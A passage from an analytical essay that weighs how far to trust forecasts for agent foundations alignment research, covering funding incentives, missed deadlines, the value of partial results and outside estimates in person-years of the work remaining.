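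The same post asks for new sources of funding, which is normal for independent researchers but gives them a reason to sound hopeful. For *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, White and Hind (2015) interviewed ten people who had run British studies in general practice. Some said that researchers gave funders optimistic schedules to win grants. White and Hind list this as a political cause of bad estimates, separate from poor data and ordinary overconfidence. A funder should therefore discount a schedule in a grant application more heavily than one in a private notebook.

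No published evidence shows that any agent foundations researcher has skewed a forecast for money. Wentworth's lower odds in 2024 are unlikely to have helped him raise funds. Incentives can also favour pessimism, because an organisation that campaigns to halt AI has a stronger case if alignment research looks hopeless. MIRI was therefore not a neutral judge when it gave its verdict of "far too slowly", though the verdict may be right.

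The small number of cases is a more serious limit. Three of Wentworth's dated forecasts had come due by the end of 2025, and none came true. A forecaster who is right half the time would miss all three one time in eight. Two of the misses, the late algorithms and the late core concepts, have the same cause, the unfinished theory of abstraction. If they count as one failure, the same forecaster would do this badly one time in four. The overrun of 2.3 to 2.9 times comes from one person's remark about one plan. It roughly agrees with the other evidence, but it is not a measurement of Kosoy's or ARC's overruns and should not be treated as one.

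### Arguments for a lighter discount

Lateness arguably matters less than the formula implies, because unfinished theory is valuable. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that without half-finished agendas, people would have to rely more completely on AI's own judgement about what to study. The proof about natural latents is a small example. Other people and their AI models could work on the conjecture because Wentworth and Lorell had stated it exactly. They cannot yet do the same with an idea that exists only in someone's head, or with the informal parts of Kosoy's proposal for aligned AI.

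The argument is therefore good for definitions and exact conjectures but weak for everything else. It is even weaker if Kosoy is right that the theory must cover every basic feature of agency. In any case, the value of partial results is a reason to fund the work but not evidence about whether the forecast date is right.

Another argument is that success may come suddenly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that earlier that year, people used techniques related to one advance to solve other important problems within a few days. The lognormal formula makes a very early finish extremely unlikely. The curve for conjectures instead implies that the research has the same chance of succeeding each year until it does. Under that assumption, and with the same median of 17.5 years, the chance of finishing before AI rises from 25% to 35% in the long case and from 1% to about 11% in the short case.

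For the short case, this assumption matters more than the spread. It would be reasonable if one insight could complete the work, as a proof settles a conjecture, but Wentworth expected to spend five of the eight years turning concepts into something that works on real systems. A sudden insight would not remove that stage unless AI could also do most of the engineering. Sudden success is more plausible for his next concept than for the whole plan, so 11% is probably too high.

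A third defence is that the odds are low but the work is cheap. Shallow Review estimates that at most ten people work full time on natural abstractions. If each cost as much as a member of Kosoy's laboratory, about $200,000 a year, the total would be $2 million a year, which is small compared with Resolution's grant of $160 million. Even a 1% chance of solving alignment would be worth far more than the work would cost.

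This is correct about money, but the same reasoning would justify any cheap project with a 1% chance of success. The main loss is the other work these researchers would have done. Kosoy considers competent researchers scarcer than money, and people who can do this mathematics could also study trained networks or check the work of AI systems.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests a better way to decide. It multiplies the probability of each date for AI by the difference a strategy would make if AI arrived then. If the short case has a two-thirds probability, it contributes 0.7 percentage points to the plan's chance of finishing in time (two-thirds of 1.1%), while the long case contributes 8.5 (one-third of 25.5%). More than nine-tenths of that chance comes from the less likely case. Funding a complete theory is therefore mostly a bet that AI will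 take longer than now seems likely, and someone who funds it for the short case should ask for partial results that AI can use.

### Outside estimates of the remaining work

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, looks at effort instead of dates. It puts all work on AI safety and alignment since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle estimate of 10,000, and guesses that alignment is 10–20% done. It concludes that the field is not on track to finish before superintelligence arrives.

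The middle estimate implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, but the total could be anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000 if both inputs vary over their full ranges. Most of the counts are rough estimates from AI models, whose answers differed considerably.

Wentworth's record happens to give a similar share, 13–17% (three years out of a total of 18 to 23). The agreement between the two figures adds little support to either, because one covers the whole of alignment and the other a single plan.

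The essay's historical comparisons are more useful. Making steam engines safe took an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. The Apollo programme and the rocketry behind it took about 3.5 million person-years in 69 years, because a government could speed up the work by paying for more people. Mathematicians have spent only about 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP in 55 years, and more funding would not have added many, since few people can do the work. AI has since weakened that last comparison. One promising route the essay mentions involves the permanent and the determinant, and the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson described have settled a central question about them, which a count of person-years could not have predicted.

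If alignment is like Apollo, most of today's work counts towards the total, and adding people will finish it sooner. If it is like P versus NP, it depends on an abstract advance that very few people are looking for. In that case, much of the 10,000 person-years would count for little, and the estimate of "10–20% done" would be far too high. The essay names agent foundations and infra-Bayesianism among the places where the advance might come from.

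The essay's author leans towards the first view. He expects AI safety to be more like air or nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions layer by layer, than like cryptography, on which Kosoy models her programme. If he is right, a ten-year delay in producing a theory of agents may do little harm. In Kosoy's view, the layers would rest on unchecked assumptions, and the same delay could be fatal.
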